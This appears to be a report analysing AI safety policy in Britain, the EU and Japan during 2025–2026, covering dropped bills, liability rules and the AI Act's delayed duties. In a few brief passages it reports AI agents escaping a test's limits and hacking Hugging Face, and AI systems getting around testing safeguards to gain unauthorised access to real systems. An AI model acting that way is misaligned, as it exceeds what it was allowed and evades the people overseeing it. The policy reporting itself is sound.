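By autumn 2026 British ministers were talking very differently about AI, with an emphasis on safety. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority". He said the country was entering the age of superintelligence and that human beings must stay in charge of machines. He added that the prime minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table because the government took the risks seriously.

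Narayan built the speech around the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The four inspectors were a modest start to solving this. He concluded that government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and presented UK AISI as such an institution.

The 1833 inspectors in the analogy had a legal right to enter factories, whereas UK AISI sees a company's model only if the company agrees. Narayan said "we will legislate wherever necessary", but named no bill on frontier AI and gave no date for one. The only deadline was for a small commitment, that UK AISI would publish an initial view that same afternoon of the areas where technical standards most needed progress.

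Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, went further on 30 November before the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, his core principle was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He told the committee that AI could "tip into a technology that creates significant harm", ABC News reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

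Burnham based the warning on a letter from UK AISI's directors, which he had asked the institute to publish. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is dated 29 November, the day before the hearing. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the letter's central judgement that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors believed this but remained "highly uncertain". They wrote more firmly that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

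They also gave some reasons for thinking that self-improvement had come closer. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that one was OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. OpenAI was valuing its own product, and the estimate measures how much the agents did rather than how well they did it. Still, it is a more concrete basis for a warning than most ministerial speeches offer.

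Burnham asked other countries to agree on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

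The second and third demands could become law without much difficulty, since the EU's AI Act already contains comparable duties on risk assessment and incident reporting. A government can require companies to monitor their systems and keep a way of shutting them down, but it can't meet the first demand by passing a law, because the research problem behind it is unsolved. Faisal reports that de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham in the same letter that nobody knows a method for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend.

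Burnham wants to set out the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact", which the G20 would sign at its November 2027 summit, which Britain will chair. He admitted that the world couldn't wait that long, The Straits Times reported. In the meantime, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. Both measures are voluntary, like the arrangements made at Bletchley. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

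Burnham's firmer domestic commitments were mainly about cyberattacks. He said AI tools had helped with a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and he promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would tighten security rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties would bind hospitals, energy companies and IT providers, but they would not require frontier developers to test their models.

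The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. It gave no breakdown, so the total doesn't show how much more testing the government intends to fund.

Burnham still said that AI could create good jobs and "drive growth", and his cabinet committee is to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers. But his announcement in November 2026 was mainly about keeping control, whereas Starmer's in January 2025 was mainly about winning a race and left safety to the detail.

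### Brussels, Tokyo and Seoul in late 2026

A similar shift was visible in Brussels before Burnham's statement. Von der Leyen signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. The signatories, most of them heads of state or government, wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

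Von der Leyen's appeal is stronger on mandatory testing than anything in Burnham's four guardrails. But she addressed it to companies, governments and the UN, and did not attach a proposal to change EU law. The appeal also does not show that the Commission had given up on simplification, since the AI Omnibus had amended the AI Act only two months earlier.

No British, South Korean or Japanese leader was on the Finnish list. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, singled out the British absence because Burnham had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. The call stayed open for signatures, so the list shows only who had signed by then.

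The Japanese government's language moved both toward growth and toward safety. In June 2026 the government published a draft revision of its Basic Plan, about six months after adopting the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that officials wanted to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers on the misuse of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had raised fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

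In November Takaichi took the same message abroad. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), a Nippon.com report, covered her appeal for cooperation. However, Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that she called for better regulation of AI at the meeting but did not sign its closing document. About two weeks later Nippon.com ran the headline *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). Takaichi's government was talking more about the dangers of AI than it had a year before, but it was still talking about Japan's rank in AI.

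South Korea is the hardest to classify. A shift back towards safety under Lee's government remains unproven, and the absence of a South Korean name from the September list is too little evidence to establish whether the government changed its tone.

### Pledges that can be checked

Much of this language can't be tested. There is no agreed ranking of AI powers, for example, so South Korea could claim third place at any time. The pledges below can be checked against a date, a sum, a headcount or a legal text. Several, such as Britain's promise to build computing capacity, fall outside the four measures of AI safety policy, so meeting them would show only that a government had kept its word on growth.

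| Government | Pledge and date | Deadline | Evidence that would test it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | At least 20 times more public computing for AI research (January 2025) | 2030 | Installed capacity | None |
| **UK** | Support and expand the AI Safety Institute (January 2025) | None | Annual budget and technical staff | Resources |
| **UK** | £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and public services (November 2026) | None stated | The share spent on testing | Resources |
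| **UK** | Details of new international standards from UK AISI (November 2026) | Before the G20 meeting in Miami | The published document | Evaluation practice |
| **UK** | Manchester Compact (November 2026) | November 2027 | A signed text, then any duty in British law | Promise; binding rules if enacted |
| **EU** | €200 billion for AI (February 2025) | None | New money, as opposed to funds already announced | None |
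| **EU** | Triple data centre capacity (April 2025) | Five to seven years | Installed capacity | None |
| **EU** | Simpler application of the AI Act (April 2025) | None | Duties and dates in any amending law | Binding rules |
| **South Korea** | Grace period on fines under the AI Basic Act (September 2025) | Length not yet set | The final decree and any fines | Enforcement |
| **South Korea** | ₩10.1 trillion for AI (November 2025) | 2026 budget | The adopted budget and the safety institute's share | Resources, for that share only |
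| **Japan** | J-AISI at 200 staff (December 2025) | None | Total and technical headcount | Resources |
| **Japan** | J-AISI at about twice its size (December 2025) | "Immediately" | Total and technical headcount | Resources |
| **Japan** | More than ¥1 trillion for AI (December 2025) | None | Successive budgets | None |
| **Japan** | An AI summit in Japan (December 2025) | As early as possible | A date and a host city | Promise |

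## Bills that were promised or proposed and then dropped

The two clearest losses since 2024 are Britain's frontier AI bill and the EU's AI Liability Directive. Neither ever became law, so dropping them freed no company from an existing duty, but injured people and safety researchers lost something governments had offered them.

### How the British bill slipped

By November 2024 Labour was promising binding rules for the leading AI developers in 2025. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had planned to publish the bill before Christmas but now expected it no earlier than the summer, because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Peter Kyle had decided on a larger bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech.

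The larger bill was also much harder to pass. The original plan covered a handful of companies and tests they had already agreed to. Copyright set AI developers against musicians, publishers and film-makers, and that spring the House of Lords voted against the government several times over copyright in a different bill. Once Kyle put both subjects in one bill, the safety measures could not go ahead until the copyright dispute was settled.

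Kyle left the department in September 2025. His successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed in early December that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), which drew on reporting by Politico. Ministers planned instead to address AI harms through the Online Safety Act, and child sexual abuse material through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. These measures cover what people see online and what criminals make with AI, but they don't guarantee that UK AISI can test a new model.

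The 2026 King's Speech did not include a frontier AI bill either. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker contrasted the government's cybersecurity legislation with its hesitation over AI safety. The speaker attributed the hesitation to a fear of impeding growth, with Europe as the warning example.

### Compulsory testing and the end of the technology department

Work on one part of the original plan, compulsory testing before release, seems to have continued after the bill was dropped. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that this work had lapsed in the last months of Keir Starmer's government. Compulsory testing was the most important part of the plan for frontier AI, because it would have stopped companies from refusing the tests.

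Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in his first week. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that an enlarged business department took some of DSIT's work, and the culture department took online harms and digital inclusion. Burnham dismissed Kendall and put the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in the Cabinet Office.

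After the UK tech ministry was abolished, three departments shared its work. *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* (Howse and Figueiredo, 2026) reported an expectation that this would slow policymaking. Critics warned that legislation could stall. Supporters thought the new structure might eventually produce a more coordinated approach, and AI policy did move closer to the centre of government.

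Kendall had all but ruled out the bill seven months before DSIT was abolished, so the abolition can't explain why the bill was dropped, though it may have slowed a revival. But a minister who attends cabinet is better placed to get time in Parliament for a bill than a junior minister in DSIT was, and by September Narayan was under pressure to ask for that time.

Much of that pressure followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

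*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that month that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that they would not support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but were open to narrower measures. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left every option open without committing the government to any of them.

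### A cybersecurity bill as a substitute

The main opportunity to legislate was a bill that ministers had written for another purpose, the security of essential services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been in development for more than five years, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The government introduced it in the Commons in 2025.

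On 12 October the government set out what it might add. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists three possibilities:

- a way to identify and report serious AI incidents;
- the same for near misses, in which something goes wrong without causing serious harm;
- better protection of essential services against loss of control.

Ministers promised only to "explore" or "look at" these ideas and said they would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators concerned.

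A week later they tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026) interprets the new clause as much more powerful in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for the website UnHerd. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions if they refused. It could reach these companies through those that the bill already covers. If an electricity company relies on an AI model, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers and so come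 under the same rules. This could apply even to the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

These two accounts are compatible, because a clause can give ministers a broad power that they intend to use modestly, and Smith, who opposes the clause, would naturally describe the most it could allow. The clause would place no duty on developers until ministers wrote the regulations. But if Smith is right about its scope, it would give ministers a statutory power over frontier developers that they have never had, and one stronger than anything Labour spelled out in 2024.

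Smith's complaint about procedure is persuasive. The government added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Labour's 2024 plan would have started with a public consultation, and a dedicated bill would have gone through all its stages in both houses with its subject in the title.

The bill was not yet law in early December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December. The two houses are usually settling their last disagreements at this stage. The bill's ordinary reporting rules would already cover some incidents that compromise a system without interrupting a service, which are fairly close to near misses. But those rules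 apply to service operators, and an AI developer that loses control of an agent in its own laboratory may not count as one.

### The ten gaps

MPs gave the most detailed list of what Britain still lacks. On 13 October Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would also assess the AI protections proposed under the cyber bill.

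Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November and identified ten gaps. The last column of the table below compares these gaps with what ministers had announced.

| Gap | What is missing | Government plans by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Harms and thresholds** | A definition of which harms and risks are acceptable | No legal definition announced |
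| **2. Model access** | A statutory power to examine models | Possible under the new clause, on Smith's reading |
| **3. Verification** | Independent checks of companies' safety claims | Support for the field promised, without details |
| **4. Internal use** | Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | No binding controls announced |
| **5. Evidence before release** | Proof of safety before the public gets a model | Testing powers possible under the new clause, but no stated link to release |
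| **6. Incident reporting** | A duty to report | Under consideration, including near misses |
| **7. Power to stop** | A power to restrict or halt deployment | Powers to restrict access explored in September |
| **8. Irreversible release** | Safeguards for models that a developer can't take back once published | No specific safeguards announced |
| **9. Liability** | Clear responsibility and redress for harm | No new rules announced |
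| **10. Whistleblowers** | Sufficient protection for staff who report dangers | No new protection announced |

The bill that Labour promised in 2024 and later dropped would have dealt with only some of this. It would have secured access to models and put UK AISI on a statutory footing, but ministers never said it would let anyone block a model's release or compensate victims. The committee goes considerably further, recommending a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, alongside targeted rules for known risks.

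In September the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had also listed problems with existing protections, including uncertain legal liability, the lack of an effective remedy and the difficulty of finding out what caused a harm. The EU's withdrawn directive addressed the last of these.

Governments normally have two months to answer a Commons committee, so a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is not due until mid-January 2027. Burnham's four guardrails of 30 November overlap with several of the gaps, especially on verification and incident reporting, but he attached no bill to them. The next day, Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws."

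### Reasons for not legislating

The best argument for dropping the bill is that voluntary cooperation produced results. UK AISI built expertise and tested leading models without any power to compel companies, and in October 2026 its scientists were evaluating the latest generation. A law might have made companies less cooperative, so that they handed over only the minimum required.

Byrne's committee accepts that the institute's work has been invaluable and that cooperation made it possible, but argues that cooperation guarantees none of what a government would need in a crisis: access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the institute disagree about a danger. The voluntary system was always going to look best while companies had little reason to refuse. At least one frontier model has since reached the public without UK testing.

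Ministers could also argue that rules date quickly. The cyber bill's history supports them, since work on it began before ChatGPT existed, and a statute with fixed technical tests from 2021 would be of little use now. But Labour had promised a right of access for an expert body that could change its tests at any time, which would have dated more slowly. The committee's answer to rapid change is more flexible regulation, and the October clause takes much the same approach by leaving the details to later regulations.

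A third defence is that most of the companies are abroad. The committee itself says American and Chinese firms develop the majority of the most advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. If those firms found British rules a nuisance, they could release their models in Britain late or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

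Those numbers are a weak argument against a frontier AI bill, because Britain reached 7% without one. Other laws or commercial choices must account for the British delays. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is a better guide to how much extra regulation might add to delays, though it doesn't separate the effect of the AI Act from that of the EU's privacy and competition rules. An increase of that size matters for a country with no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. Whether it outweighs a guaranteed chance to examine the models depends on how dangerous one thinks they are, and UK AISI's directors had become more worried about that by November.

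Narayan offered a less convincing defence at Labour's conference in the autumn. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

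John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work in Britain may face a civil claim from the copyright owners, but that isn't a ban, and developers can buy licences. The closest British test, Getty Images' case against Stability AI, didn't settle the matter because Getty dropped its training claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. Copyright law also doesn't stop a company from training a model in California and selling it in London, which is how nearly all frontier AI reaches British users.

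### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

The European proposal concerned compensation for harm caused by AI. In most EU countries, a person who sues for damages has to show that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. That can be close to impossible with AI, because the company holds the records and even an expert may be unable to say why a model produced a particular result.

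In September 2022 the Commission proposed two remedies. Under Article 3, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. The claimant would first have to ask the company for the evidence and then show the court that the claim was plausible. The court would limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached the duty in question unless it proved otherwise.

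Article 4 dealt with causation. The court would presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output if three conditions held:

1. The claimant proved the fault, or the court presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant proved that the output had caused the damage.

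The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. The directive would have left most of the burden of proof with the claimant, easing it only for the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, which claimants are least able to see. National law would still have decided what counted as damage and how much to pay.

The EU already had another text on the way, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It became law in late 2024 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if nobody was careless.

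| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| **Basis of the claim** | Fault | A defect, with no need to show fault |
| **Main defendants** | The system's provider or its user | The manufacturer and, in some cases, importers and others in the supply chain |
| **Harm covered** | Whatever national law compensates, which may include discrimination and lost income | Death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to private property or data |
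| **Disclosure** | For high-risk AI systems | For any product |
| **Presumptions** | From the fault to the AI output | Of a defect, of causation, or of both, under set conditions |

### One claim under both directives

Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants. The system puts a well-qualified woman near the bottom because its training data led it to treat career breaks as a bad sign. She misses out on a job paying €40,000 a year.

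Under the withdrawn directive, she would first ask the employer and the developer for the system's logs and test results. If they refused, she could show a court that she met the job's requirements and that other women with career breaks had also done badly. The court might then order disclosure. If the documents showed that the developer had never examined its training data for bias, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, that would establish fault, and the court could presume that the fault had caused her low score. She would still have to prove that she was rejected because of the score, and her national law would have to allow compensation for the rejection.

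Her claim fails under the Product Liability Directive because the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, however defective the system is. She could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but not for the wages. She also couldn't use the directive against the employer, which neither made nor imported the system.

Other laws would help her somewhat. Under EU equality law, the employer has to disprove discrimination once an applicant has established facts that suggest it, but those facts are hard to get. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a court could take the employer's silence into account. The disclosure rule in the AI Liability Directive was meant to address this kind of obstacle.

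The result would be the opposite if AI software in an insulin pump gave the same woman an overdose. The Product Liability Directive would then help her more than the withdrawn text, because she would not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She would have to show a defect and an injury, and disclosure and presumptions would make that easier.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February, the last day of the Paris summit. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. It formally withdrew the proposal in October.

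Member states had shown little enthusiasm for the proposal, and some lawmakers thought it unnecessary so soon after the AI Act and the new product rules. Companies would have had to follow three overlapping laws, two of them untested. Because the proposal was a directive, which each country writes into its own law, there would have been 27 somewhat different versions. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, denied that American pressure had influenced the Commission's wider push for lighter rules and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive.

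The proposal overlaps with the Product Liability Directive in cases like the insulin pump, but only slightly in cases like the job applicant's. Hiring and credit are among the main areas the AI Act treats as high-risk, and the typical harm in both is discrimination or lost money, which that directive doesn't cover. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who assessed the proposal for the European Parliament's research service in 2024, had recommended widening it into a regulation on software liability. A regulation would have addressed the complaint about 27 national versions without giving up the claims.

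The Commission also never tested its prediction of "no foreseeable agreement". The Parliament had not yet voted on its position. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading the Parliament's work on the text, opposed the withdrawal, as did members of other groups. The Commission may well have been right that the member states would eventually have blocked the directive, but it withdrew the proposal before they had to do so openly.

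### Whether a broken promise is a retreat

The British bill and the European directive could reasonably be left out of this account. British AI companies had no statutory testing duty in December 2024 and had none two years later, so the UK's binding rules are unchanged. Dropping the European directive likewise left existing rules as they were. Governments often drop bills, many for good reasons, and treating every abandoned plan as deregulation would make governments that proposed rules look worse than those that never did.

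That case is too generous to the British government. The government had repeated the promise in Parliament and set a date for it, and voluntary testing was acceptable as a temporary arrangement partly because a law was expected. Kendall made her remarks about four weeks before the deadline. Ministers never held a public consultation that might have shown the plan to be unworkable. They reportedly first delayed the bill to stay in step with Washington, so in this case the language and the policy changed together. The government retreated from a commitment, and the retreat is more serious than it would have seemed in 2024, when no AI agent had yet broken out of a test and attacked another company. The October clause could reverse part of that retreat if it becomes law and ministers use it.

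The EU's retreat was narrower. The Commission kept the stronger of its two texts for people physically injured by AI, and that law is still due to take effect on the date lawmakers set in 2024. People who lose a job or a loan because of AI got nothing to replace the dropped directive. Even if it had passed, it would have been of limited use to a job applicant in 2026, because she would have had to prove a breach of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which lawmakers have postponed.

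## The EU rules that were delayed

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. This is the largest formal postponement by any of the four governments. The regulation also permanently loosened some parts of the Act and tightened others.

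### From proposal to law

The Commission published its draft on 19 November 2025 as part of an effort to make EU rules cheaper for businesses to follow. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

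The two sides had hoped to agree in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they were still arguing about the list of regulated products. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May and, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, intended to adopt it before 2 August. If they had missed that date, companies would have had to comply with duties that lawmakers were about to suspend.

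The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The procedure took eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act.

The vote in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The number of votes against had hardly grown since March, but 151 more members abstained.

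### Old and new dates

| Rule | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
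| Marking of AI-generated content, for new systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | None |

The marking rule requires companies whose AI generates text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that other software can detect. The Commission wanted to give existing systems six extra months to comply. The Council's announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, says lawmakers cut this to three, but the law allows four. That period has ended, so the rule now covers both old and new systems.

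Other transparency duties started on time. From August, banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The Omnibus also kept the existing bans, the list of sensitive areas, the maximum fines for large companies and the timetable for general-purpose models. National Law Review therefore warned companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause.

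### What lawmakers weakened

Some changes reduce what companies have to do even after the new dates:

- Companies that make or use AI used to have to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, and the law adds that they don't have to guarantee any particular level.
- AI in a product counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component", and lawmakers narrowed that term. Software that merely saves energy in a lift, for example, no longer counts unless its failure could endanger people.
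- Machinery has left the main part of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission must identify by August 2027 where existing safety law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching AI Act duty.
- Companies that decide their system is exempt from the high-risk rules still have to register it, but with fewer details.
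- Companies somewhat too large to count as small businesses get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.
- Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights now have to request a company's AI Act documents through the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. They can still go directly to the company where another law allows it.

The Omnibus weakened the duty on staff knowledge, which had applied since February 2025. The change is small, but it contradicts a common claim about the law. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, says that nothing already in force was rolled back.

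The machinery change could matter more. Lawmakers intended the level of protection to stay the same, and machines remain subject to their own safety law. But the AI-specific requirements for an industrial robot now depend on rules that the Commission has yet to write. If those rules aren't ready by August 2028, the robot's maker will have no equivalent of the AI Act's duties to meet at that point.

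### What lawmakers tightened

The Omnibus added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. The first covers AI that makes or alters realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. The second covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* traces the ban on "nudification" to the scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

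A general image generator can produce such material even if nobody designed it for that, so lawmakers had to decide when selling one becomes illegal. A company may not put a system on the EU market in either of these cases:

1. The system's purpose is to produce the banned material.
2. The material is a foreseeable and repeatable result that users can get without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

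Suppose a company sells an image generator for fashion advertising. Selling it is illegal if users can easily and repeatedly make it undress people in photographs and the company has no effective filters. The company can keep selling it if it has good filters and repairs them when people find a way round, even if someone occasionally succeeds. A business that uses the generator breaks the law only if it sets out to make the banned material.

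The ban on intimate images doesn't cover cartoons or images of people who have given explicit consent. The ban on child abuse material allows authorised work such as criminal investigations, and testing whether a system complies. Breaking either ban carries the Act's highest fines.

The AI Office also gained a wider role. Under the original Act, it could supervise an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same company had made both. That power is now exclusive, and it also covers cases where the two come from different companies in the same corporate group, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model underneath it, so the AI Office supervises ChatGPT, whereas a German company that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model would normally answer to the German authorities. National authorities remain responsible for several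 sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control, courts and much of finance.

In these cases the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, demand access to an AI system and impose fines. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can also charge it a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. UK AISI has never had statutory powers like these, though they apply to finished AI systems and give little indication of how much testing the office will do.

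### One company under the old and new dates

A hypothetical independent company with 60 employees sells software for ranking job applicants. It launches a new program on 2 August 2026, the day the high-risk duties were originally due to begin. Hiring is one of the listed areas, and the company can't claim an exemption for minor tasks because the program profiles people. The table uses the text of the Act as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

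| Duty | 2 August 2026, original law | December 2026 | From 2 December 2027, if the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks; check training data for bias | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep technical documentation and logs; write instructions for employers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Design the program so that a person can oversee it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Run a quality management system | Yes | No | Yes, with some parts simplified |
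| Assess compliance, declare it and register the program | Yes | No | Yes |
| Take measures on staff knowledge of AI | Stricter version | Softer version | Softer version |
| Tell applicants if they are talking to a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Today the AI Act places almost no hiring-specific duties on the company. Lawmakers also postponed the section that classifies systems as high-risk, so the company's program doesn't yet count as high-risk. The duties for employers who buy the program, such as having a trained person oversee it and telling applicants about it, also start in December 2027.

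EU privacy and equality law still apply, as do the AI Act's bans. The company may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias in the program, provided it meets strict conditions. Lawmakers allowed this early so that companies could prepare. For the next year, though, the AI Act doesn't require the company to check for bias. If a woman with a career break sued it today for never having examined its training data, she couldn't rely on the Act's data rules.

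"If the duties apply" in the table's last column is an important condition. The Act has always exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, until their makers significantly change the design. By moving the start of the duties, lawmakers also moved the cut-off for this exemption. The company's program would have missed the exemption under the original dates, but now qualifies for it. Three versions of the same business show the effect:

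- The company leaves the design alone. It owes none of the high-risk duties in December 2027, or in any later year, for sales to private employers.
- The company significantly redesigns the program in 2028. It then owes all of them.
- A competitor launches a similar program in January 2028. It owes all of them from the first sale.

According to the law's preamble, a company that lawfully sold at least one copy before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model under the exemption. Programs meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

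The number of companies that benefit will depend on what counts as a significant change. Hiring software gets frequent updates, and a company that replaces the software's underlying model will probably lose the exemption. But the Omnibus leaves open whether retraining on new data also counts, and it gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and then call every update minor.

### Whether the standards were ready

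The Commission's main reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, for example, but does not specify how a company should measure either. Harmonised standards fill in these details. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding duty, and following it costs much less than developing its own method and defending it to an authority.

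CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, took on the work in 2023. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, their original deadline was April 2025. The Commission then moved it to August 2026, the month the duties were due to start, but the same slides projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of that year. Officials were therefore planning for the possibility that the standards meant to explain the law would arrive after the duties had started.

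In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted an exceptional shortcut that let a draft skip the final formal vote if the public consultation went well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the consultation would go into the next version of the standard.

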